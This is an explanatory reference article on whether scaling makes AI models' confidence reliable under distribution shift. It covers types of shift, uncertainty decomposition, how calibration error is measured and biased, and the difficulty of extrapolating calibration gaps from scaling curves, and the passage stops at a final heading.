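# Does scaling make AI models' uncertainty reliable under distribution shift, or is a change of architecture needed?

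## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated when its inputs change?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days. If it rains on about thirty of them, and the forecaster's other percentages are similarly accurate, the forecaster is well calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) used this definition for weather forecasts, and it applies to machine learning almost unchanged. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) outputs a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these is its confidence. That confidence usually becomes less reliable when the inputs a model meets in use differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more data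 will fix this, or whether models need parts built to represent uncertainty.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the definition down for the top prediction. For an input X with true label Y, let Ŷ be the label the network ranks highest and P̂ the probability it attaches to that label. The network is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

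So of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. (A stricter condition, canonical calibration, demands that the whole list of class probabilities match the frequencies. A model can meet Guo's condition while its second and third choices carry nonsense numbers.)

The outer P in that equation is a probability over a particular population of inputs and labels, so a model can only be called calibrated with respect to a particular population. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model's calibration gap is its ECE under shift minus its in-distribution ECE.

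Forecasts can also be calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. One forecaster announces a 30 percent chance every morning. Another announces 90 percent on a quarter of mornings and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Dawid mentions the constant forecaster as a reason why calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call this the climatological forecaster and say that it lacks sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. In their simulation, it passed a standard calibration check just as well as an ideal forecaster who knew the current state of the atmosphere. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

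A classifier can likewise achieve a calibration gap of zero by outputting the overall class frequencies for every input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe such predictions as "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". They can even stay calibrated under some shifts. The constant forecaster keeps a gap of zero in any new city where it also rains on 30 percent of days, without having learned anything about weather. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also separates easy cases from hard ones, which is one reason researchers report proper scoring rules (scores, such as log loss, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities) alongside ECE.

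### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). Different shifts change different factors, but people debating scaling tend not to distinguish between these shifts.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule, p(y|x), does not. For example, a pathology laboratory that uses a different staining protocol gets slide images with different colours, but the protocol doesn't affect which tissue is tumour. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers on slides of this kind. Covariate shift can make a model miscalibrated even though each input keeps its correct probability, because calibration is an average over inputs. Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.8 to both sharp and grainy photographs, but is right on 90 percent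 of the sharp ones and 60 percent of the grainy ones. If two thirds of the photographs are sharp, the model is right 80 percent of the time overall, which matches its confidence. If only one third are sharp, it is right 70 percent of the time, but its confidence is still 0.8.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same under a covariate shift if and only if, at each confidence level, the inputs that receive that confidence have the same average true probability before and after the shift. The inputs themselves can look different. In one of the paper's examples, they move from a bell curve centred at −0.5 to one centred at +0.5, and the calibration error stays the same because the model's confidence and the true probability both depend only on the distance from zero. The theorem also implies that a model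 whose confidence equalled the true probability for every single input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. Optimists about scale hope to approach this ideal, which is demanding because it includes inputs unlike anything in the training set.

Even a model that gives the correct probabilities before a label shift becomes miscalibrated after it. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while each class goes on producing the same kinds of input. The standard example, used in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), is an outbreak of pneumonia. The disease causes the same cough as before, but a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. Applying Bayes' rule to the set-up in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) shows that, for a given input, the new probability of a class is proportional to the old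 one times the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old frequency. Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 20 percent chance of pneumonia when 5 percent of patients have it. If that share rises to 20 percent, the correct figure for an identical patient is about 54 percent.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines prevalence shifts across 30 medical image classification tasks and lists poor calibration on deployment data among the consequences. Anyone who knows the new class frequencies can easily correct a model that was calibrated on the old population. A larger model still needs this information, because the weights of a network of any size contain nothing about an outbreak that began after training.

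Sometimes the labelling rule itself changes, so the same input can have a different correct label. Researchers call this concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays that radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a laboratory that moves the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive. It concludes that any remedy must involve further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

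Finally, an input may belong to none of the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. None of the ten classes is correct for these images, so the definition of calibration has nothing to compare the confidence with. Counting every answer as wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the right confidence would then be zero, and a network whose ten probabilities sum to one must give its top choice at least 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues instead looked at whether the networks became less confident on such images, which is reasonable to want but is a different property from calibration.

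In real deployments, these shifts usually occur together. In Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-ray test, the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of disease all change at once. The calibration error measured on that test combines several effects, and correcting one may leave the others unchanged.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A person who knows no Swahili would put 50 percent on heads for a fair coin toss, and also 50 percent on "head" if asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use these two cases to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much anyone learns. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge,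 and looking the word up in a dictionary removes it.

A probability of 0.5 alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from the model's lack of knowledge, and much of the argument for special architectures starts from this limitation. A network that outputs one probability distribution per input has no separate place to record the difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter when a system must answer regardless. It does matter when the system can decline to answer or collect more data. Calibration as Guo and colleagues define it does not depend on this distinction, so a method could get better at separating the two kinds of uncertainty without its confidence becoming any more accurate.

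Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part that more data would remove, which is too vague for a debate about scaling because it leaves out where the data comes from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives an example in which every training example has x = 0 and a label decided by a fair coin toss, while the label at x = 1 equals a hidden bit fixed in advance. A billion more examples at x = 0 would leave the prediction for x = 1 at 50:50, but a single example at x = 1 would settle it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more data from the same source removes, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data from elsewhere removes.

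In a noisy version of the construction, Young lets a small share of the training data come from x = 1. The uncertainty then falls, but if the share is one in a million, it takes on the order of a million examples to fall much. So a tenfold larger dataset may help a great deal under shift if the added data covers new kinds of inputs, but hardly at all if it only adds more of the kinds already covered.

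Researchers still disagree about the vocabulary. *Position* (2025), a critique of these concepts as applied to language-model agents, identifies three definitions of epistemic uncertainty that can conflict: disagreement, the number of models that could plausibly explain the data, and how poorly the training data support a prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

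### Temperature scaling and scaling

The names are unfortunate, since temperature scaling has nothing to do with making a model larger. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before that step. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.88. At T = 2 it drops to 0.73. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy doesn't either. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves the predicted classes alone in this way. (The temperature setting of a chatbot is the same formula put to another use: people turn it by hand to vary the text.)

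Engineers choose the temperature T by minimising log loss on held-out labelled data, which normally come from the training distribution. This T corrects the network's average overconfidence or underconfidence on that distribution. If a shift makes the network more overconfident, the old T is too small, and choosing a better one requires labels from the new population or an assumption about it.

Scaling here means increasing parameters, training data or training compute while keeping the model's design the same. More parameters widen the range of functions a network can represent, and more data narrow down which of those functions fits. More compute makes it possible to increase both, or to train for longer on the same data. The three usually increase together, so comparing a small old model with a large new one cannot show which of them caused a difference. *Revisiting the Calibration of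 Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) separated these factors for image classifiers. It compared different sizes within a model family, and models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Because the models pretrained on different amounts of data also differed in how long they had trained, further tests varied the number of images with training steps fixed, and the number of steps with images fixed.

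### Four meanings of "a change of architecture"

When Minderer and colleagues call architecture a major determinant of calibration, they mean the backbone, the main body of the network. They compare vision transformers, which adapt a design from language processing, with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Neither type has a component designed to represent uncertainty.

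Strictly speaking, only adding a dedicated uncertainty component to a network is a structural change. Ovadia and colleagues tested one example, a network whose last layer holds a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. They also tested deep ensembles, in which several ordinary networks train separately from different random starting points and the system averages their predictions. An ensemble adds networks without changing the structure of each one. Some remedies classed as architectural alter only the loss or add a recalibration step. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a network towards slightly less than 100 percent on the correct class, and temperature scaling recalibrates a trained network's outputs without changing the network itself.

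Evidence that one kind of change improves calibration does not show that the others would. If a transformer stays better calibrated than a convolutional network on blurred photographs, the backbone matters, but the result doesn't show that an uncertainty component would help, because the transformer had none. An ensemble may beat a single network because it averages predictions, and testing whether a component inside one network could do as well would take a separate experiment. Ten networks also have ten times the parameters of one, so the comparison mixes the number of models with their total size. If label smoothing closes a calibration gap, the fault was probably in the training, and the architecture was adequate. Separating these effects is laborious but possible. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models to compare five training methods and ten recalibration methods, and examined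 ensembling and fine-tuning from large pretrained models as separate questions.

### How the dispute arose

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that deeper and wider networks were more accurate than small ones but also more overconfident. Two years later Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened as images moved away from the training data, that a temperature fitted beforehand did not prevent this, and that ensembles performed best under heavy shift. But in 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that in most of the image-model families they studied, the larger models stayed better calibrated under shift. Some researchers have since argued that larger models trained on broader data will become reliable under shift without a change of architecture. Others argue that the architecture must change, because a single output distribution cannot separate ignorance from chance, and ignorance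 is what grows when inputs become unfamiliar. A third view is that the problem comes from training objectives. Guo and colleagues had already observed that after a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. For language models, Mattei and Loureiro note that calibration is fairly good after pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text, and that later fine-tuning with reinforcement learning damages it.

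## How is calibration under shift measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Much of the evidence in the dispute over scaling consists of calibration errors measured on test data. A test set may hold only one prediction with confidence 0.8317, so nobody can check directly how often predictions at exactly that level are right. Researchers instead sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With n predictions in m bins, B₁ to Bₘ, the formula that Minderer and colleagues use is

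ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / n) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)|

where |Bᵢ| is the number of predictions in bin i. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions in-distribution and 1,000 under shift, and its confidence is always either 0.95 or 0.70.

| Data | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
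| In-distribution | 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Shifted | 0.95 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Shifted | 0.70 | 500 | 225 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.07 in-distribution and 0.25 under shift, so the calibration gap is 0.18. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.825 on the shifted data, while its accuracy fell from 78 to 57.5 percent.

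### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Binned ECE can be too low because errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.92 and are right 97 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 93 percent of the time. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 in each half, but the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error and often understates it. They also recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured its remaining error. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

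Binned ECE can also be too high because test sets are finite. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 predictions at confidence 0.8, on average 20 will be right, but in a particular test it might be 18 or 23. The bin's measured accuracy will typically miss 0.8 by about 0.06, and because ECE uses absolute differences, misses in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier. With 200 test examples and the usual 15 bins, the model repeatedly appeared to have a large calibration error.

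The estimator's bias has been found to be worst for perfectly calibrated models. This makes it harder to show that scale has closed the calibration gap, because the closer a model gets to perfect calibration, the larger the share of its measured error that comes from the estimator.

Finer bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer predictions in each bin, which adds noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives the best number of bins, which grows with the cube root of the test set's size. With that number of bins, its bound on the total bias shrinks only in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labelled examples. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions, which gave less bias than bins of equal width.

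In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error by fitting a recalibration function on part of the test data and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the rest. An imperfect function finds only some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is at or below the true error. They compared estimators on tasks built from real classifiers so that the true error was known. For two-class problems, most of the estimators that use the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for versions of their estimator.

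### How accuracy changes the bias

The finite-sample bias would matter less if it were the same for every model, because comparisons between models would survive it. Minderer and colleagues showed that it depends on accuracy. Let A be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let C be its confidence. They worked with the squared difference between accuracy and confidence, which is easier to analyse than the absolute difference. In a bin with nᵢ predictions, the expected estimate exceeds the true squared difference by

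(1/nᵢ) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]).

The variance of A is α(1 − α), where α is the accuracy in the bin, so it is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 percent. Leaving the other two terms aside, chance alone produces a typical difference of 0.05 in a bin of 100 predictions at 50 percent accuracy, and 0.03 at 90 percent. The covariance term lowers the bias further when right answers within a bin tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which Minderer and colleagues expect of more accurate models.

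The number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse a study's conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a set of convolutional image classifiers that differed in size, amount of pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, the points fell close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down. Extra bins add more bias to the ECE of less accurate models, so the more accurate models look worse calibrated than the others with few bins and better calibrated with many. Larger models are usually more accurate, so a study of scale could find that calibration improves or worsens with size from the same predictions, depending on the number of bins.

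The same bias can also inflate the calibration gap between in-distribution and shifted data, since accuracy usually falls under shift and shifted test sets are often small. Minderer and colleagues measured ECE with 100 equally filled bins. Their in-distribution test set had 40,000 images, or 400 per bin, and one of their shifted sets, of deliberately difficult photographs, had 7,500, or 75 per bin. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence and accuracy differ by chance, by an average of about 0.012 in a bin of 400 predictions at 90 percent accuracy and about 0.046 in a bin of 75 at 50 percent. The estimator alone could therefore produce a gap of 0.03 between two such test sets. Using samples of equal size removes part of the problem. Minderer and colleagues also recommend looking at ECE and accuracy together, because the set of models that no other model beat on both measures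 rarely changed when they computed ECE differently.

### Smooth ECE and root-mean-square error

Even with unlimited data, ECE has another flaw, which is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster changes to 51 percent on odd days and 49 percent on even days, the forecasts are slightly better, but their ECE jumps to 0.49, because it rains every time the forecaster says 51 percent and never when the forecaster says 49 percent. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses an example like this to prove that ECE is discontinuous. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) counts this among the measure's main problems, along with the difficulty of estimating it. Whether the jump shows up after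 binning depends on where the bin edges fall. For the second set of forecasts, a single bin from 40 to 60 percent gives an error of zero, while two bins that meet at 50 percent give 0.49.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving weighted average. At each confidence level, the method averages the differences between outcome and prediction, giving more weight to predictions close to that level. The weights follow a bell curve, and the method sets the curve's width equal to the resulting calibration error. In the rain example, the positive and negative differences at 51 and 49 percent largely cancel, and the smooth ECE is about 0.06. A small value guarantees that small changes to the predictions would make them perfectly calibrated.

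Binned and smooth ECE can differ for the same predictions. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's examples, the binned ECE is 0.161 and the smooth ECE is 0.138. (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure, also called smooth ECE, that smooths the outcomes instead of the differences.) The discontinuity of binned ECE may seldom cause trouble in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE stayed close to a smoothed version for pretrained image classifiers.

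Root-mean-square calibration error keeps the bins but squares each difference, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. If 90 percent of predictions are perfectly calibrated and the other 10 percent are off by 0.5, ECE is 0.05 and the root-mean-square error is 0.16. Roelofs and colleagues chose the squared form because, they argue, extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. With the same bins, root-mean-square error is never lower than ECE, so a reader cannot compare one study's ECE with another's root-mean-square error.

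### What the Brier score and log loss add

Proper scoring rules need no bins, because they score each prediction separately. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. With several classes, the usual version sums the squared differences across classes. Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both. They differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score (p − y)² never exceeds 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the model gave zero probability to what happened.

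Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the average of any strictly proper score splits into a part for calibration and parts for how informative the forecasts are and how uncertain the outcome was to begin with. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a version that separates what the model lost from what nobody could have known. For the two-class Brier score it reads

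E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

Here Y is the outcome and S is the model's probability. C is how often the event happens among cases that receive the same S, and Q is the true probability given everything in the input. The terms on the right measure miscalibration, information the model discarded, and uncertainty that would remain even if the model predicted Q.

In their example, inputs come in two equally common kinds. The event happens 90 percent of the time for the first kind and 10 percent for the second. A model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the kinds and 0.09 is irreducible. A model that predicts 0.99 for the first kind and 0.01 for the second separates them fully, and its overconfidence adds only 0.0081 to the irreducible 0.09, so its Brier score is about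 0.098. The constant model has the better ECE, 0 against 0.09, although almost anyone would choose the overconfident one.

The decomposition also shows how much of the increase in error under shift is due to miscalibration. In the table at the start of this section, where Y is whether the model's answer is right, the Brier score rises from 0.156 in-distribution to 0.291 under shift. Miscalibration accounts for 0.057 of that increase and the remaining terms for the other 0.079. Even perfect recalibration on the shifted data would leave a score of 0.229, because recalibration changes the model's confidence without adding any information. Some of the remaining error may be irreducible, since no model can identify what is in a photograph that is blurred badly enough.

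Reporting accuracy alongside ECE doesn't reveal when confidence is uninformative. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a widely used vision transformer and replaced its confidence on every ImageNet photograph with one number, its accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 images. The predicted labels stayed the same, so accuracy remained at 85 percent, while ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling only reduced ECE to 0.026. The replacement did worsen log loss, which rose from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score, which rose from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge point out that many influential papers, including those of Guo and colleagues and of Minderer and colleagues, concentrate on ECE and accuracy in their main text.

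Proper scores, such as log loss and the Brier score, can mislead because they may improve with accuracy even when calibration gets worse. Minderer and colleagues found that both scores closely tracked classification error, so before comparing models they subtracted the part of each score that accuracy predicted. A larger model with a lower log loss under shift is a better predictor there, but its stated confidence may still be less reliable than a smaller model's.

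### Raw and temperature-scaled figures

Studies report calibration error either for a model's raw confidences or after temperature scaling. The raw error shows whether users can rely on the released model's confidences. If researchers fit the temperature on in-distribution data, the error after scaling shows whether a correction made before deployment still works after the shift.

When a model is underconfident in-distribution, its raw ECE can fall under shift while its ECE after temperature scaling rises. Suppose a two-class model has confidence 0.75 on every in-distribution input and is right 85 percent of the time. On shifted inputs, its confidence is 0.70 and it is right 70 percent of the time. Its raw ECE falls from 0.10 to zero, so the shift seems to have improved its calibration. But a temperature that raises 0.75 to the correct 0.85 also raises 0.70 to about 0.79. After scaling, ECE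 is zero in-distribution and about 0.09 under shift.

Minderer and colleagues observed this pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of image classifiers that was underconfident on ordinary photographs. Its calibration error could fall as images became more corrupted, but after temperature scaling the error rose with corruption, as it did for every other family. They suspect label smoothing is the cause, since this was the only family trained with it. In a separate test on a related network, the amount of label smoothing that gave the best calibration before temperature scaling depended on how corrupted the images were. After temperature scaling, training without label smoothing gave the best calibration at every level of corruption.

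Researchers can also fit a temperature on labelled examples from the shifted data. This shows how much of the calibration error is overall overconfidence or underconfidence, which adjusting the temperature could remove. But someone deploying the model seldom has those labels, so a low error obtained this way doesn't show that the model is reliable in use.

Measured calibration also depends on the choice of labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used images and sentence pairs that many people had labelled, and compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the full spread of human answers. When scored against that spread, the single-label temperature gave a worse Brier score for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters, but the results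 suggest that part of the overconfidence measured on ambiguous questions depends on whether the test treats people's disagreement as error or as part of the correct answer.

### Ranking measures

Several common measures of uncertainty depend only on the order of the confidences. The best known is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For confidence, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove more generally that, for two-class scores, recalibration that never reverses the order of two predictions leaves AUROC unchanged, apart from ties.

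A more accurate model can therefore rank its answers better and still be worse calibrated. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.25 on the shifted data. Suppose a larger model takes the same test. It gives confidence 0.99 to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.90 to the other 500, of which 200 are right. Its accuracy is higher, at 65 percent, and so is its AUROC, at 0.77. But its ECE is also higher, at 0.295, because it is 90 percent confident in the second group of answers and only 40 percent of them are right.

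In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. Minderer and colleagues compared two convolutional classifiers from the same family. One had a classification error 0.08 lower than the other's but an ECE 0.009 higher. For abstention rates up to 70 percent, the more accurate classifier had the lower total penalty for mistakes and abstentions, whatever penalty they assigned to a mistake.

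In that comparison, the models abstained on a fixed share of cases, and the ranking of their confidences determined which ones. Many real systems instead use a fixed confidence threshold, which makes calibration matter a great deal. If the model in the table answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9, its error rate on those answers is 10 percent in-distribution and 30 percent under shift. The share of cases it answers falls just from 60 to 50 percent, so someone monitoring only that share could easily miss the tripling of the error rate.

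Tests of whether a model can detect unfamiliar inputs often use AUROC as well, comparing confidence on familiar inputs with confidence on inputs from outside the model's classes. A model with confidence 0.99 on every familiar image and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one gets a perfect score, even though it is 98 percent confident about images for which it has no correct answer. Its confidence scores do separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but using them to do so requires choosing a threshold, which usually takes examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

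### Three sources of confidence in language models

An image classifier gives one probability for each class, so its confidence is fairly clear. A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers measure its confidence in three ways.

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D act like a classifier's output. It works poorly for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Suppose the model gives these three forms probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and gives "Rome" the remaining 0.05.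 The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.40, although the total probability of answering Paris is 0.95.

Sampling avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues draw many answers to the same question, and a second language model shortens each one so that all the Paris answers fall into one group. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and it is compared with whether that group's answer is correct. This confidence depends on how the second model groups the answers and on the sampling temperature. It is also coarse when there are few samples. With ten, for example, it can only be a multiple of 0.1.

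Finally, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the other two figures. A model may write "90 percent" beside an answer that it gives in only 60 of 100 samples.

These methods can also score different answers. Token probability applies to one particular wording, agreement to the most common answer across many attempts, and stated confidence usually to the single answer the model has just written. If the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, switching to agreement changes the measured accuracy as well as the confidence. Question format also matters, because the top choice among four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, while an open question has no such minimum. If one study uses token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and another uses stated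 confidence on open ones, the difference between their calibration errors is weak evidence of which model is more reliable. The same problem arises within a single study if the familiar test is multiple-choice and the unfamiliar one is open-ended, because the measurement method changes along with the data.

Switching to the Brier score doesn't solve the problem if researchers apply it only to the confidence in the top answer, a practice that Chidambaram and Ge criticise in work on language models. For example, a model might choose among 1,000 possible answers, always be wrong, and give its top choice a probability just over 0.001. Its Brier score would be almost zero, the best possible, if calculated from that probability alone, but about 1 if calculated from all 1,000.

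## What result would show that scaling closes the gap?

The claim that scaling closes the calibration gap can mean several things, some of which are hard to test. Let G(N) be the calibration gap of a model with N parameters, in a series of models that share a design. As N grows, G(N) might shrink towards zero, or towards a positive floor that further growth does not remove. It might also shrink only because larger models make fewer mistakes, while their confidence responds to unfamiliar inputs no better than before. The criteria below for telling these outcomes apart are this reference's own synthesis, except where a particular paper is credited.

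No experiment can show that a gap is exactly zero, so researchers must set a tolerance before they see the results. If the tolerance is 0.02, a model has closed its gap on a particular shift when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below 0.02. This test only works for models that exist, and most claims about scaling concern models that nobody has built yet, so they depend on extrapolation.

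### Telling a floor from a slow decline

In an invented example, where N is the number of parameters in billions, one series of models has a gap of 0.12·N^(−0.15), which tends to zero as N grows. Another has a gap of 0.05 + 0.07·N^(−0.35), which never falls below 0.05.

| Parameters | Gap with no floor | Gap with a floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 10 billion | 0.085 | 0.081 |
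| 100 billion | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 1 trillion | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| 10 trillion | 0.030 | 0.053 |

From 1 to 100 billion parameters, the curves with and without a floor differ by less than 0.005. With 7,500 test images and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 0.005, before any estimator bias. A researcher who stopped at 100 billion could therefore fit either curve and reach either conclusion. Without a floor, the gap falls by 29 percent with every tenfold increase in size, while with a floor it falls by 32 percent, then 21, 12 and 6. But that slowdown becomes obvious only at sizes where the gap itself already shows which curve is right.

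Researchers have the same trouble extrapolating training loss, which they have studied far more. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built a synthetic set of training runs and found two curves that fitted it to within 1 percent of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the range of the data, the curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of runs, predictions from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Calibration gaps are probably harder to extrapolate, since each one is a difference between two noisy estimates.

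Mlodozeniec and Frei conclude that forecasts should account for every near-best fit instead of a single one. A test for a calibration floor can do the same. Researchers would fit G(N) = F + a·N^(−b), where F is the floor, and report the range of F over all fits nearly as good as the best. If the whole range is below the tolerance, the data favour closure. If it is all above, they favour a floor. If the range includes the tolerance, the question is open, whichever curve fits best.

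Leaving the floor, F, out of the formula doesn't avoid the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models from the Pythia family and found that omitting the floor changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two. But when the floor is included, *Skaling* (2026) notes, the data constrain it only weakly and the other coefficients shift to compensate. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted curves to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied greatly. They write that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

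It is therefore worth keeping the largest models out of the fit and checking the prediction against them. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) did this for two ways of training a model. The fitted curves predicted that one would overtake the other at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops of compute, but it did so at 200 to 300. The formula may also have the wrong shape. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found that ECE first rose and then fell as model size increased in one family of small image classifiers.

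Even a gap that tends to zero may close too slowly to matter. The curve that tends to zero in the table would not reach 0.02 until about 150 trillion parameters. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) fitted scaling exponents for a different calibration error, the mismatch between a model's uncertainty about the text it generates and its log loss on human text. They found exponents close to zero for prose, and they calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times more data. Anyone who claims that scaling will close the gap should therefore also give the model size at which they expect that to happen.

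### When only accuracy improves

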